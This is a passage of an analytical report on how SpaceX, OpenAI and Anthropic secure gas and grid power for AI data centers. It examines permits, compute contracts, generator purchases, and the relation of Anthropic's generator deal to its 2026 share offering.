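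Mississippi had let the turbines run without an air permit for up to 12 months because they were on trailers and therefore "temporary". The dispute is over whether federal law allows that. Holbrook and colleagues say the federal exemption for portable engines does not cover turbines of this size. Any turbine that burns at least 10 million Btu of fuel an hour, enough for roughly 1 MW of electricity, must meet a federal emission standard. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed this in a January 2026 rule. The permitted Southaven turbines are far above that threshold, averaging about 29 MW each.

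Particle News reports that the EPA found xAI had run turbines in violation of federal law. This may refer to the January rule, a general rule, so the safer conclusion is that the rule weakens xAI's defense, not that the EPA has already decided the case.

SpaceX kept expanding despite the lawsuit, reportedly adding 19 turbines between late March and early May. That would bring its total to 46, up from the 27 in the complaint. Particle News also reports 46 turbines but compares them with permits for 15. Those permits are probably for the Memphis site, where Shelby County issued them, so the comparison seems to mix two plants. Even so, 46 is more than the 41 turbines Mississippi approved for the permanent plant.

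The case appears unresolved. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September that Mississippi's exemption was still under challenge in federal court, and on 24 November Newsroom America described the legal battles over the Memphis campus as ongoing. Neither reports a ruling on the NAACP's claims, and it is unclear how far the case has progressed.

SpaceX gained time by running the turbines first and defending them later, so Southaven was supplying power while other developers were waiting for permits. But a judge could order SpaceX to turn off turbines that its customers now rely on.

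### Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX

Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would rent all the computing at Colossus 1, which has more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed a larger deal. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

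By October, the two companies had greatly expanded the arrangement. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what each had told regulators and found that Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. Anthropic expects to receive all the capacity in December 2026 and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month. At that rate, it will spend about as much on SpaceX's computers every five weeks as it reportedly spent on all of OnePWR's generators.

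Neither company has published how much power the expanded deal involves, but the earlier terms allow a rough estimate. In June, the $1.25 billion a month covered about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. If these used as much power per chip as the 220,000 at Colossus 1, they needed about 440 MW:

$1.25 billion × 12 ÷ 440 MW = about $34 million per MW a year

$3.1 billion × 12 ÷ $34 million = about 1,100 MW

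The result is about 1.1 GW, which happens to equal the computing load that OnePWR's generators could run off-grid. It could be wrong by several hundred megawatts, because newer chips use more power and the two companies may have changed the price. The estimated price is about twice the $16 million per megawatt that 22V Research found in recent deals for complete capacity, which fits Anthropic's statement that short-term computing costs it significantly more.

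If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic will have more computing on SpaceX's power this winter than it can run on its own generators for at least another year. Some of SpaceX's power doesn't depend on a utility, so it could count as "power autonomy" in Fortune's sense. But the autonomy would be SpaceX's, because it owns the turbines, holds the permits and decides who gets the computers.

The NAACP's lawsuit could also affect Anthropic, though it is not a defendant. If a court ordered SpaceX to stop most of the Southaven turbines, Colossus 2 would lose much of its power, and Anthropic would probably lose some of the computing it rents there. OnePWR's generators could not replace the chips and buildings that SpaceX also supplies.

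### How soon the SpaceX deals could end

Anthropic cannot count on keeping this capacity until 2029. Neither company can cancel the contracts during their initial periods, one of which ends in January 2027 and the other in March. After that, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take back the computers under one contract by early April 2027 and under the other by the end of May.

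SpaceX wanted this flexibility. Cape Fear Advisors quotes a post by Musk from 28 May: "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." A few days later, SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that if the agreements ended, it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own AI models. SpaceX had a reason to stress this, because it was arguing that it didn't have to publish the contract. A company generally has to publish a contract on which its business substantially depends.

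SpaceX also has good reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. One customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. Replacing it would be hard unless demand for computing stayed very high. SpaceX is therefore unlikely to cancel without a strong reason, such as needing the chips for its own models. The notice period also lets Anthropic leave if cheaper capacity becomes available.

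If SpaceX did cancel, Anthropic would struggle to fill the gap. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the SpaceX capacity could end before Anthropic's longer-term capacity arrives. Anthropic expects to spend about $46 billion on longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, while the SpaceX deals will cost about $37 billion a year at the full rate. Anthropic has another $213.8 billion of commitments that can be terminated or that depend on a partner's financing, buildings or approvals. It expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

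OnePWR's generators would help little in the spring of 2027, because any that were ready to install would still need a site, gas, a permit and chips.

The SpaceX deals help explain why Anthropic would want generators. Anthropic pays about $37 billion a year for computing that a competitor can withdraw, so it has an obvious motive to build up its own supply. This supports Fortune's reading as a description of what Anthropic wants, but contracts of this size are hard to reconcile with "power autonomy" as a description of what it had secured by November 2026.

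### Gas at OpenAI's Texas campuses

OpenAI's largest data centers belong to Stargate, its construction program with Oracle, the investment company SoftBank and others. The first Stargate campus is in Abilene, Texas. Pandey and colleagues name Oracle and the developers Crusoe and Lancium as partners there.

Crusoe bought the turbines from GE Vernova. They are aeroderivative turbines, smaller machines based on aircraft engines. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says Crusoe chose them to avoid a seven-year wait for combined-cycle turbines, which use their own exhaust heat to make extra electricity. The three main manufacturers had decided against a large expansion because they remembered the collapse of a gas boom in the early 2000s. After Crusoe's purchase, other developers also bought aeroderivative turbines, and the wait for those grew too.

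Even at full output, the gas turbines planned for the Abilene campus would cover less than a third of its planned capacity of about 1.2 GW. A December 2025 Financial Times report, quoted by a reader on Cleanview's site, describes a plant of 10 turbines totaling 361 MW. The campus must get most of its power elsewhere, presumably from the grid, though some accounts call the turbines off-grid.

The Shackelford County campus, also in Texas, relies entirely on gas for its power. Vantage Data Centers is building it for Oracle and OpenAI, with 1.4 GW of IT capacity and no grid connection. On 10 September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that it would start operations "imminently". It is unclear whether it has started.

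Cleanview reports that Vantage ordered more than 670 engines, totaling 2.58 GW, for the second Stargate site. That is well above the 2.1 GW minimum implied by Holbrook and colleagues' count. Vantage may have ordered more engines than it initially installed, or the higher figure may include spares or a later phase.

The difference affects the estimate of how much computing Anthropic's own engines could run. The higher count implies 1.84 MW of generators per megawatt of IT capacity. At that ratio, Anthropic's 1.7 GW would run about 0.9 GW of computers off-grid instead of 1.1 GW. The lower estimate deserves more weight because Project Jupiter's fuel cells are not the only evidence for it.

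OpenAI does not have to own or maintain any of these engines, but its partners' problems still affect it. Its contracts with Oracle for Shackelford and Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that has struggled to get a permit and gas, are worth more than $150 billion. Vantage also owns the Virginia data center whose turbine plant failed in the summer of 2026. Depending on the contracts, Oracle or Vantage might owe OpenAI compensation if a site is late or unreliable, but OpenAI would still be short of computing capacity.

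### OpenAI's plans in Ohio

OpenAI's most ambitious gas project is in Pike County, Ohio. Latitude Media (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would be the tenant of a data center there with 8 GW of IT capacity. The developer, SB Energy, plans 10 GW of new power supply, including 9.2 GW of gas. According to POWER, a trade magazine, the Trump administration presented the gas complex in February as the centerpiece of a trade deal with Japan.

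Ten gigawatts of supply for 8 GW of computing is a ratio of 1.25, well below Shackelford's. After cooling and losses, that leaves little for spare machines, so the campus will probably need a grid connection. A ratio that low might be enough with large, efficient turbines and little cooling power, but running a site of that size without the grid would be a considerable risk.

The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) published a 13 March letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with questions about gas power in OpenAI's plans for Abilene, Jupiter, Shackelford and the Ohio project. The letter, written before OpenAI became the Ohio tenant, gives their sizes as 1.2, 1.2, 1.4 and 9.2 GW, a total of 13 GW.

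That total mixes two kinds of figure. The Texas and New Mexico numbers are close to the size of the computing, while the Ohio number is the size of the gas plant. Counting only generating capacity, with Jupiter's newer fuel-cell design, gives:

0.36 GW + 2.45 GW + 2.1 to 2.6 GW + 9.2 GW = about 14 to 15 GW

On this measure, Anthropic would have 3.5 to 3.7 GW of gas power if OnePWR's machines were separate from those planned for its Texas campus. OpenAI's partners plan about four times as much, but most of that depends on the Ohio plant, which could take many years to finish. Without the plant, OpenAI's total would be about 5 GW, much closer to Anthropic's.

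### What OpenAI has said about gas

Altman gave OpenAI's clearest public view of gas at a US Senate hearing in May 2025. Asked about the future of power for AI, he said that in the short term it "probably looks like more natural gas", according to Truthdig's *OpenAI’s New Energy Chief Is a Trump Administration Natural Gas Evangelist*. The left-leaning news site presents the remark as part of a wider alliance between technology companies and the Trump administration, and links it to OpenAI's choice of an energy chief who had promoted gas in government.

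Altman's answer was a short-term forecast about the industry. It did not commit OpenAI to anything and left room for the company to prefer other sources later, but it proved accurate for OpenAI's partners over the next 18 months.

In January 2026, OpenAI promised to pay for the energy infrastructure that its Stargate sites need, so that the sites would not raise other customers' bills. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI could do this by funding grid improvements or by securing its own energy supply. Many details were still unclear. Anthropic made a similar promise three weeks later.

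The January promise is consistent with Altman's earlier remark, and an on-site gas plant would be one way to fulfill that promise. OpenAI's public position has therefore changed more in emphasis than in substance. The company first described gas as a practical necessity and later described its own power supplies as a way to protect households.

The 361 MW of gas power planned at Abilene could reasonably be a short-term measure, because a site can keep small turbines as backup or sell them once it has enough grid power. The 9.2 GW Ohio plant would be about 25 times as large, and a developer would normally expect to run a plant like that for decades. Musfika Mishi of the energy consultancy BloombergNEF told Newsroom America that even plants intended as a bridge carry a risk of "fossil fuel lock-in", in which owners keep running them because they have already paid for them. For "short term"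 to remain a fair description, OpenAI would need to explain how its partners will replace or retire the Ohio plant.

### Ownership and the grid

The table compares the three companies as of early December 2026. The Anthropic column covers the machines Anthropic has ordered or planned for its own sites and excludes what it rents from SpaceX.

| | SpaceX | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machines | SpaceX | Developers and power suppliers | Anthropic, for OnePWR's generators |
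| Role of the grid | Replaces gas at Colossus 1; small or absent at Southaven | Probably the main source at Abilene; none at Shackelford | None at the main Texas campus as planned; unknown for OnePWR's generators |
| Progress | Running turbines since 2024 | Shackelford due to start in September 2026 | No site known to be running |
| Main difficulties | Lawsuit over permits | Long equipment waits; permit and pipeline delays in New Mexico | Site, fuel supply and permits not yet public |

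SpaceX and OpenAI each have one campus that uses the grid and another built to run without it, which suggests that they decide site by site, according to how soon a utility can deliver power. Anthropic, which also has no single policy on the grid, will probably do the same. Its purchase is therefore weak evidence of whether it wants to leave the grid permanently.

Ownership makes a clearer difference. SpaceX could start its turbines as soon as it thought the law allowed, without persuading a developer or a lender to share the risk. Holbrook and colleagues believe SpaceX most likely paid for its plant with shareholders' money. OpenAI avoids most of the upfront cost and the lawsuits but has to wait for several companies to finish their parts of each project.

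Anthropic has chosen the more expensive and more controllable arrangement for 1.7 GW of generators, but it lacks SpaceX's two years of experience running generators.

### Whether Anthropic's purchase was the largest

Fortune's headline calls the deal "the largest of its kind". In the article, Hong cites the Financial Times for the more specific claim that it is the largest direct investment in power generation equipment by an AI company. The claim depends heavily on the words "direct" and "AI company", because several larger orders serve AI data centers.

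Pandey and colleagues described an October 2025 order linked to OpenAI and Oracle as the largest ever for on-site gas power. They were probably referring to Oracle's 2.3 GW deal with VoltaGrid, which POWER also covered. That is 35 percent more capacity than Anthropic reportedly bought. However, VoltaGrid usually keeps its generators and sells the electricity, so Oracle was probably buying electricity rather than generators.

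Vantage's 2.58 GW of engines is even larger, and Vantage did order equipment. Pandey and colleagues put the full cost of engine plants at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt. At that rate, Vantage's engines would have cost $4.4 billion to $5.2 billion, well above Anthropic's $3.4 billion. But Vantage builds data centers and does not develop AI models. VoltaGrid also supplies Vantage, so this order and Oracle's may include some of the same engines.

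| Deal | Capacity | Reported price | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OnePWR | 1.7 GW | $3.4 billion | AI developer |
| SpaceX, 30 April 2026 | Not published | About $2 billion | AI developer |
| Oracle and VoltaGrid | 2.3 GW | Not published | Cloud company, probably buying electricity |
| Vantage's engines for Stargate | 2.58 GW | Not published | Data center developer |
| Microsoft and Chevron | 2.7 GW | Not published | Technology company, probably buying electricity |

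Among companies best known for developing AI models, SpaceX comes closest to Anthropic's $3.4 billion generator purchase. Its largest known turbine agreement was about $2 billion, and all its disclosed turbine purchases total $2.8 billion. Adding the estimated $1 billion acquisition of APR Energy would bring Musk's spending to about $3.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's. That total combines several transactions, so it doesn't disprove a claim about a single equipment deal.

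Google is a harder case because it develops leading AI models and also builds its own data centers. Holbrook and colleagues report that Google will deploy 900 MW of fuel cells and more than 1 GW of Mitsubishi turbines at a site in Wyoming. Together these exceed 1.7 GW, but they come from at least two manufacturers, and it is unclear how much the equipment will cost or whether Google will own it.

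The Financial Times's claim is therefore probably correct if it covers only AI developers that buy the machines themselves in one deal. Fortune's headline is too broad, because Vantage's order was larger and also supplies an AI developer. OpenAI gets the use of those engines without appearing as the buyer, so a ranking by purchaser makes Anthropic look more committed to gas than OpenAI, even though OpenAI's partners have ordered and planned far more gas power.

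## What the purchase meant for the share offering

Anthropic probably did not buy the generators to help its share offering. It signed the deal about a month before publishing its S-1 and less than two months before its shares began trading, so Fortune was right about the order of events. But OnePWR's need for money explains the timing better than the offering does, and Anthropic does not appear to have used the purchase to attract investors.

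### The order of events

Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares since at least the spring. On 1 June 2026 it filed a confidential draft of its S-1, according to *Anthropic*, a research note from the financial data firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). A confidential draft lets a company answer regulators' questions before it publishes its accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic files a confidential draft S-1 |
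| Late September | Anthropic takes over OnePWR's generator orders |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its S-1, with no share price |
| 2 November | First amendment, with a total for spending commitments |
| 8 November | The Financial Times reports the generator deal |
| 10 November | Second amendment; Anthropic sets a price range; Fortune publishes its article |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the final price at $83 a share |
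| 19 November | Trading begins |

Hong's Fortune article dates the S-1 to September, which is wrong for both versions of the document. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on 26 October, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the same date on its cover. The error puts the S-1 in the same month as the generator deal, which makes them look like parts of one plan.

### Evidence about the motive

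The timing gives Fortune's reading some support. A company about to sell shares has good reason to address its known weaknesses first, and Anthropic knew investors would read about its power supply. In the 2 November amendment, it describes access to electricity as a limit on data center expansion in several markets, including the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). With 1.7 GW of generators on order, Anthropic could have told investors it had started to solve the problem.

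But Anthropic was signing large contracts all year. Its purchase commitments rose by $211 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures that Global Data Center Hub took from the S-1. That is almost $1.2 billion a day, so the generators cost about as much as three days of new commitments. New or amended agreements after 30 June added about $245 billion more. Nearly everything Anthropic signed between June and November came "ahead of" the offering, so a contract's date is weak evidence of why Anthropic signed it.

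The history of the deal suggests a simpler motive. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, and took over the orders when OnePWR needed money to complete its purchase. Global Data Center Hub argues that developers can finance the power plants for Anthropic's data centers only because Anthropic signs long contracts. The prospect of such a contract evidently did not raise enough money for OnePWR in time. The timing of Anthropic's purchase probably depended more on OnePWR's payments to Caterpillar than on Anthropic's plans for the share offering.

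Anthropic didn't need the offering to pay for the machines either, because it still had most of the $141 billion it had raised from investors, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic's refusal to comment to the Financial Times may also count against Fortune's reading, but only weakly. A company that had bought generators to impress investors would presumably want to talk about them, but US securities law restricts how a company can promote itself while it is registering shares, and lawyers usually advise saying little outside the prospectus, the part of the S-1 that goes to investors. OnePWR, which was not selling shares, also declined to comment, so the two companies may have agreed to keep the terms confidential.

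### The purchase in Anthropic's filings

The prospectus is a better test, because Anthropic was free to describe the purchase there. EconoTimes found that the 2 November amendment does not name OnePWR, and that it is unclear whether the $895.4 billion total for spending commitments includes the generators.

The 10 November amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $5.5 billion increase is large enough to include the $3.4 billion generator purchase, but the generators probably didn't cause it. Anthropic took over the orders in September, so if it counted them at all, it should have included them in the earlier total. The amount due in the 12 months after 30 September also rose by only $0.9 billion, which seems too little for machines that Fortune expects to become available within two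 years.

Hong quotes Anthropic's filings at length but takes the details of the purchase from the Financial Times and Piper Sandler, which suggests that the 10 November amendment did not describe the deal. It is unclear whether the final prospectus mentions it.

Anthropic may have left the purchase out because it was too small to require disclosure. A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and $3.4 billion was less than 3 percent of Anthropic's cash. But investors can't pay more for shares because of a purchase they haven't heard about, and until 8 November most of them could only have guessed that the "frontier AI lab" in Piper Sandler's notice was Anthropic.

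Fortune's reading could still be right if Anthropic leaked the deal deliberately. The Financial Times published its report two days before Anthropic began its roadshow, the meetings in which executives present a company to large investors. The newspaper's source for the size of the order was one unnamed person, who could have wanted the shares to sell well. But OnePWR's owners and advisers also had reasons to publicize the deal, and no public evidence links the report to Anthropic. What Anthropic's executives told investors in private is also unknown.

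Anthropic's first annual report as a public company, due around the end of March 2027, should help show whether it has paid for the generators. If it has, its property and equipment should have grown by billions of dollars.

### Why the commitment totals differ

The generators cost 0.38 percent of the $900.9 billion in commitments, but seven times the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

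Press reports give very different totals for the commitments, mainly because Anthropic left the figure blank in its first public S-1. Global Data Center Hub quotes the unfinished phrase as "more than $[ ]". For a week, journalists and analysts had to add up figures from separate parts of the document, and they chose different parts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) then gave a narrower figure from the first amendment, counting only the minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion).

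| Total | Published | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $276.2 billion | 2 November | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud computing from all the main partners | Kahn |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | Cloud computing and chip leases | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | 28 October | All computing commitments, rounded | Mowshowitz |
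| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases | EconoTimes |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated | EconoTimes |

Most of these figures are compatible. Kahn also gives a subtotal of at least $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Adding the $120.5 billion maximum that Cape Fear Advisors found for SpaceX to Sean's $276.2 billion gives $396.7 billion, less than 2 percent more than Kahn's subtotal. They probably differ because Kahn's subtotal is a minimum and the SpaceX figure is a maximum.

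Adding up the components in the first S-1 is riskier. On 30 June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and it later signed about $245 billion of other obligations. The total is about $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories overlap.

The $900.9 billion figure is the best total because it is the most recent and Anthropic calculated it. It may still be too low as a forecast of spending, because the first S-1 also describes $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's AI chips between 2028 and 2031 that Anthropic left out of its table of commitments.

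### Power contracts that outlast the chips

Anthropic's longest commitments are for power and buildings. Some of these contracts have initial terms of 20 years with annual escalators, which raise the price by a set amount each year. Anthropic's rates are not public, but even at 2.5 percent a year, a contract that cost $100 million in its first year would cost $160 million in its twentieth and about $2.55 billion in total.

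Some of Anthropic's computing contracts are take-or-pay, meaning it must pay for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. If it used only half of what it had reserved, each unit of computing it used would cost twice as much. At some sites it must also cover fuel costs, which Global Data Center Hub describes as uncapped.

The guarantee of up to $500 million covers a US colocation provider's contract to buy electricity. A colocation provider rents out space and power in its data centers. The guarantee normally costs Anthropic nothing, but Anthropic may have to pay up to the limit if the provider can't meet its obligations under the contract.

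Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom last only five years, so in 2032 it could have a building and a power supply but no longer want any chips for them. Lenders like long contracts because they guarantee the developer an income long after the first chips are obsolete.

### Secured growth or fixed cost

Investors could see these commitments as a strength. Anthropic writes in its S-1 that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs in the past. Its third-quarter accounts support this, since it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing at higher prices. If demand keeps growing, Anthropic will have capacity its competitors may be unable to get, and the generators will let it open some sites sooner.

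The same contracts would become a burden if demand fell. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from business customers who pay by usage, many of whom can leave with little notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving some of these customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn. It expects to incur more than six times as much, $70.7 billion, in commitments of its own in the year after 30 September.

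That $70.7 billion is also slightly more than Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion, and the yearly cost will rise. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030:

$451.6 billion − $70.7 billion = $380.9 billion

$380.9 billion ÷ 3.25 years = about $117 billion a year

Anthropic therefore needs much more revenue than it has now, even if it signs no more contracts. Its cash gives it some time. As Sean points out, it also has to pay the three large cloud companies only as they deliver the computing, so it would not have to pay for late capacity until it arrived.

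Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that buying too little computing could send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company without the revenue to pay for it. According to EconoTimes, he said that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile, a level it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. If Anthropic still follows that rule, even its cautious forecast must put revenue far above today's. But its purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the six months after he spoke, and it may have become less cautious.

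Owning the generators could reduce this risk slightly. Suppose OnePWR had kept them, sold Anthropic the electricity for 20 years, and needed a 10 percent annual return on $3.4 billion. It would have had to charge about $400 million a year for the machines alone, or $8 billion over the contract. If the contract had required Anthropic to pay whether or not it used the power, and demand had collapsed after five years, Anthropic would still have owed about $6 billion. As the owner, Anthropic pays $3.4 billion once. If it no longer needs the power, it can stop buying gas and sell the machines.

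The terms Anthropic and OnePWR first discussed are not public, and a signed contract might have been shorter or easier to leave. Anthropic also has to pay most of the $3.4 billion before the generators produce any power. Still, the fixed-cost argument applies less to this purchase than to most of Anthropic's commitments, because the cost is limited and the company will own generators it can sell.

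### What the generators would be worth to someone else

Global Data Center Hub doubts that gas plants have much value without their customer. A company that leases chips to Anthropic can take them back and rent them to someone else if Anthropic stops paying, but Global Data Center Hub sees no such fallback for a gas plant built to serve Anthropic's data centers. The analysis dates from 3 November, before the generator purchase became public, and concerns plants that developers build for Anthropic under long contracts.

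The generators Anthropic took over are easier to sell, at least until it installs them. OnePWR has just sold them while Caterpillar still had many left to deliver. ServerNews reports that the orders predate a recent rise in prices, so they may now be worth more than OnePWR agreed to pay Caterpillar. Buyers of piston engines were waiting 15 to 24 months in December 2025, so the generators could also fetch a premium from buyers who want to skip the queue. That premium would probably be smaller than the six-year waitlist in the Tom's Hardware headline suggests, because that wait probably applies to large turbines.

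Installing the generators lowers their resale value, because Anthropic can't recover what it has spent on foundations, pipes and labor, and a buyer has to move the machines and apply for a new air permit. Two sales of existing equipment give a rough idea of the price. CPS Energy paid about $850 per kilowatt for four gas plants in Texas, and Musk paid less than $1,000 per kilowatt for what was probably APR Energy's fleet of mobile turbines. At $850 to $1,000 per kilowatt, Anthropic's 1.7 GW would sell for $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion, or 42 to 50 percent of what it reportedly paid. That may be optimistic, because CPS Energy got working plants on their own sites and Musk got a whole business.

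Anthropic would also be most likely to sell the generators when demand for AI had fallen, and other data center companies would then be selling too. They have placed binding orders for 75 GW of on-site power, while utilities, the obvious alternative buyers, buy relatively few engines. The resale value would therefore protect Anthropic fairly well if one campus lost its permit or its gas supply, but poorly in a general slump.

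### The price of the shares

Fortune's phrase "$1.3 trillion IPO" refers to the value of the whole company. In the offering itself, Anthropic (2026) proposed on 10 November to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion.

Some reports valued the company at $1.3 trillion and others at $1.4 trillion, depending on which end of the $70 to $78 price range they used. The final price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). That implies roughly 18 billion shares, worth $1.27 trillion at $70 and $1.41 trillion at $78.

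*Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026), published amid a sell-off in AI stocks, reported that even the top of the range was far below the $2 trillion some had suggested weeks earlier. The range came out two days after the Financial Times article, so there is no sign that news of the generators restored the earlier expectations. This is a crude test, because the sell-off could have hidden a small effect and Anthropic's bankers had probably settled the range before the article appeared.

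Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) increased the offering to 980 million shares at $83, worth about $81 billion. The underwriters, the banks that sold the shares, then used their option to buy another 147 million, which brought the total to $93.5 billion when the sale closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). About $1.96 billion of that total went to existing shareholders. Seven companies also bought $26.0 billion of shares from Anthropic in a private sale at the same price. The size of the offering can therefore be correctly given as $81 billion, as $93.5 billion with the underwriters' option, or as $119.5 billion with both the option and the private sale.

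Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion before fees, enough to cover about 20 months of commitments at the first-year rate. Buying the generators would use less than 3 percent of it.

The generators could account for very little of the price that investors paid. They cost about 19 cents a share, though their potential earnings are a fairer measure. At the earlier estimate of $6 billion a year per gigawatt after compute costs, running 1.1 GW of computers two years sooner would bring in about $13 billion, or 0.9 percent of the company's value at the offer price. By comparison, the increase from $78, the top of the range, to $83 added about $90 billion to that value.

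### What analysts and investors looked at

Several analysts examined Anthropic's prospects before the offering, and none of those discussed here gave its power supply as a reason to buy the shares. In June, Rolfes listed five things that investors still needed to learn:

- the gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers
- where the revenue came from, including how much came from Google and Amazon
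- whether Anthropic was profitable after paying employees partly in shares
- who would control the company
- the total cost of computing, and what would replace the SpaceX contract after 2029

Electricity is not on the list. According to Rolfes, the gross margin alone could move the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

Rolfes also raised Anthropic's "compute independence" score from 5 out of 10 in February to 8 after SpaceX disclosed its contract with Anthropic. This measure is very different from Fortune's "power autonomy", since the contract made Anthropic rely on a competitor that could cancel with 90 days' notice. Rolfes valued the contract because it fixed the price of a large amount of computing. The note came out more than three months before the generator deal, so it doesn't show what Rolfes thought of the purchase, but it does show that power was not among the main concerns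 in June.

Mowshowitz read the public S-1 after Anthropic made the generator deal but before the press reported it. His ten main conclusions include the size of the company's computing commitments and a prediction that it will need more computing, but none is about electricity.

Global Data Center Hub gave power the most weight, calling it the main constraint in the S-1. But it was writing for people who build, supply and lend to data centers, and it mainly asked whether Anthropic could keep paying for 20 years. An investor could take that as a reason for caution as easily as a reason to buy. Worland's article in TIME, published after trading began, treated the reliance on gas as a climate problem.

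The private sale gives a little more evidence of what mattered to large investors. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, an affiliate of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. All have businesses in chips or cloud computing, and none is mainly a supplier of electricity, gas or generators. They may have invested mostly to protect their sales to Anthropic, which are far larger than anything it has bought from the power industry.
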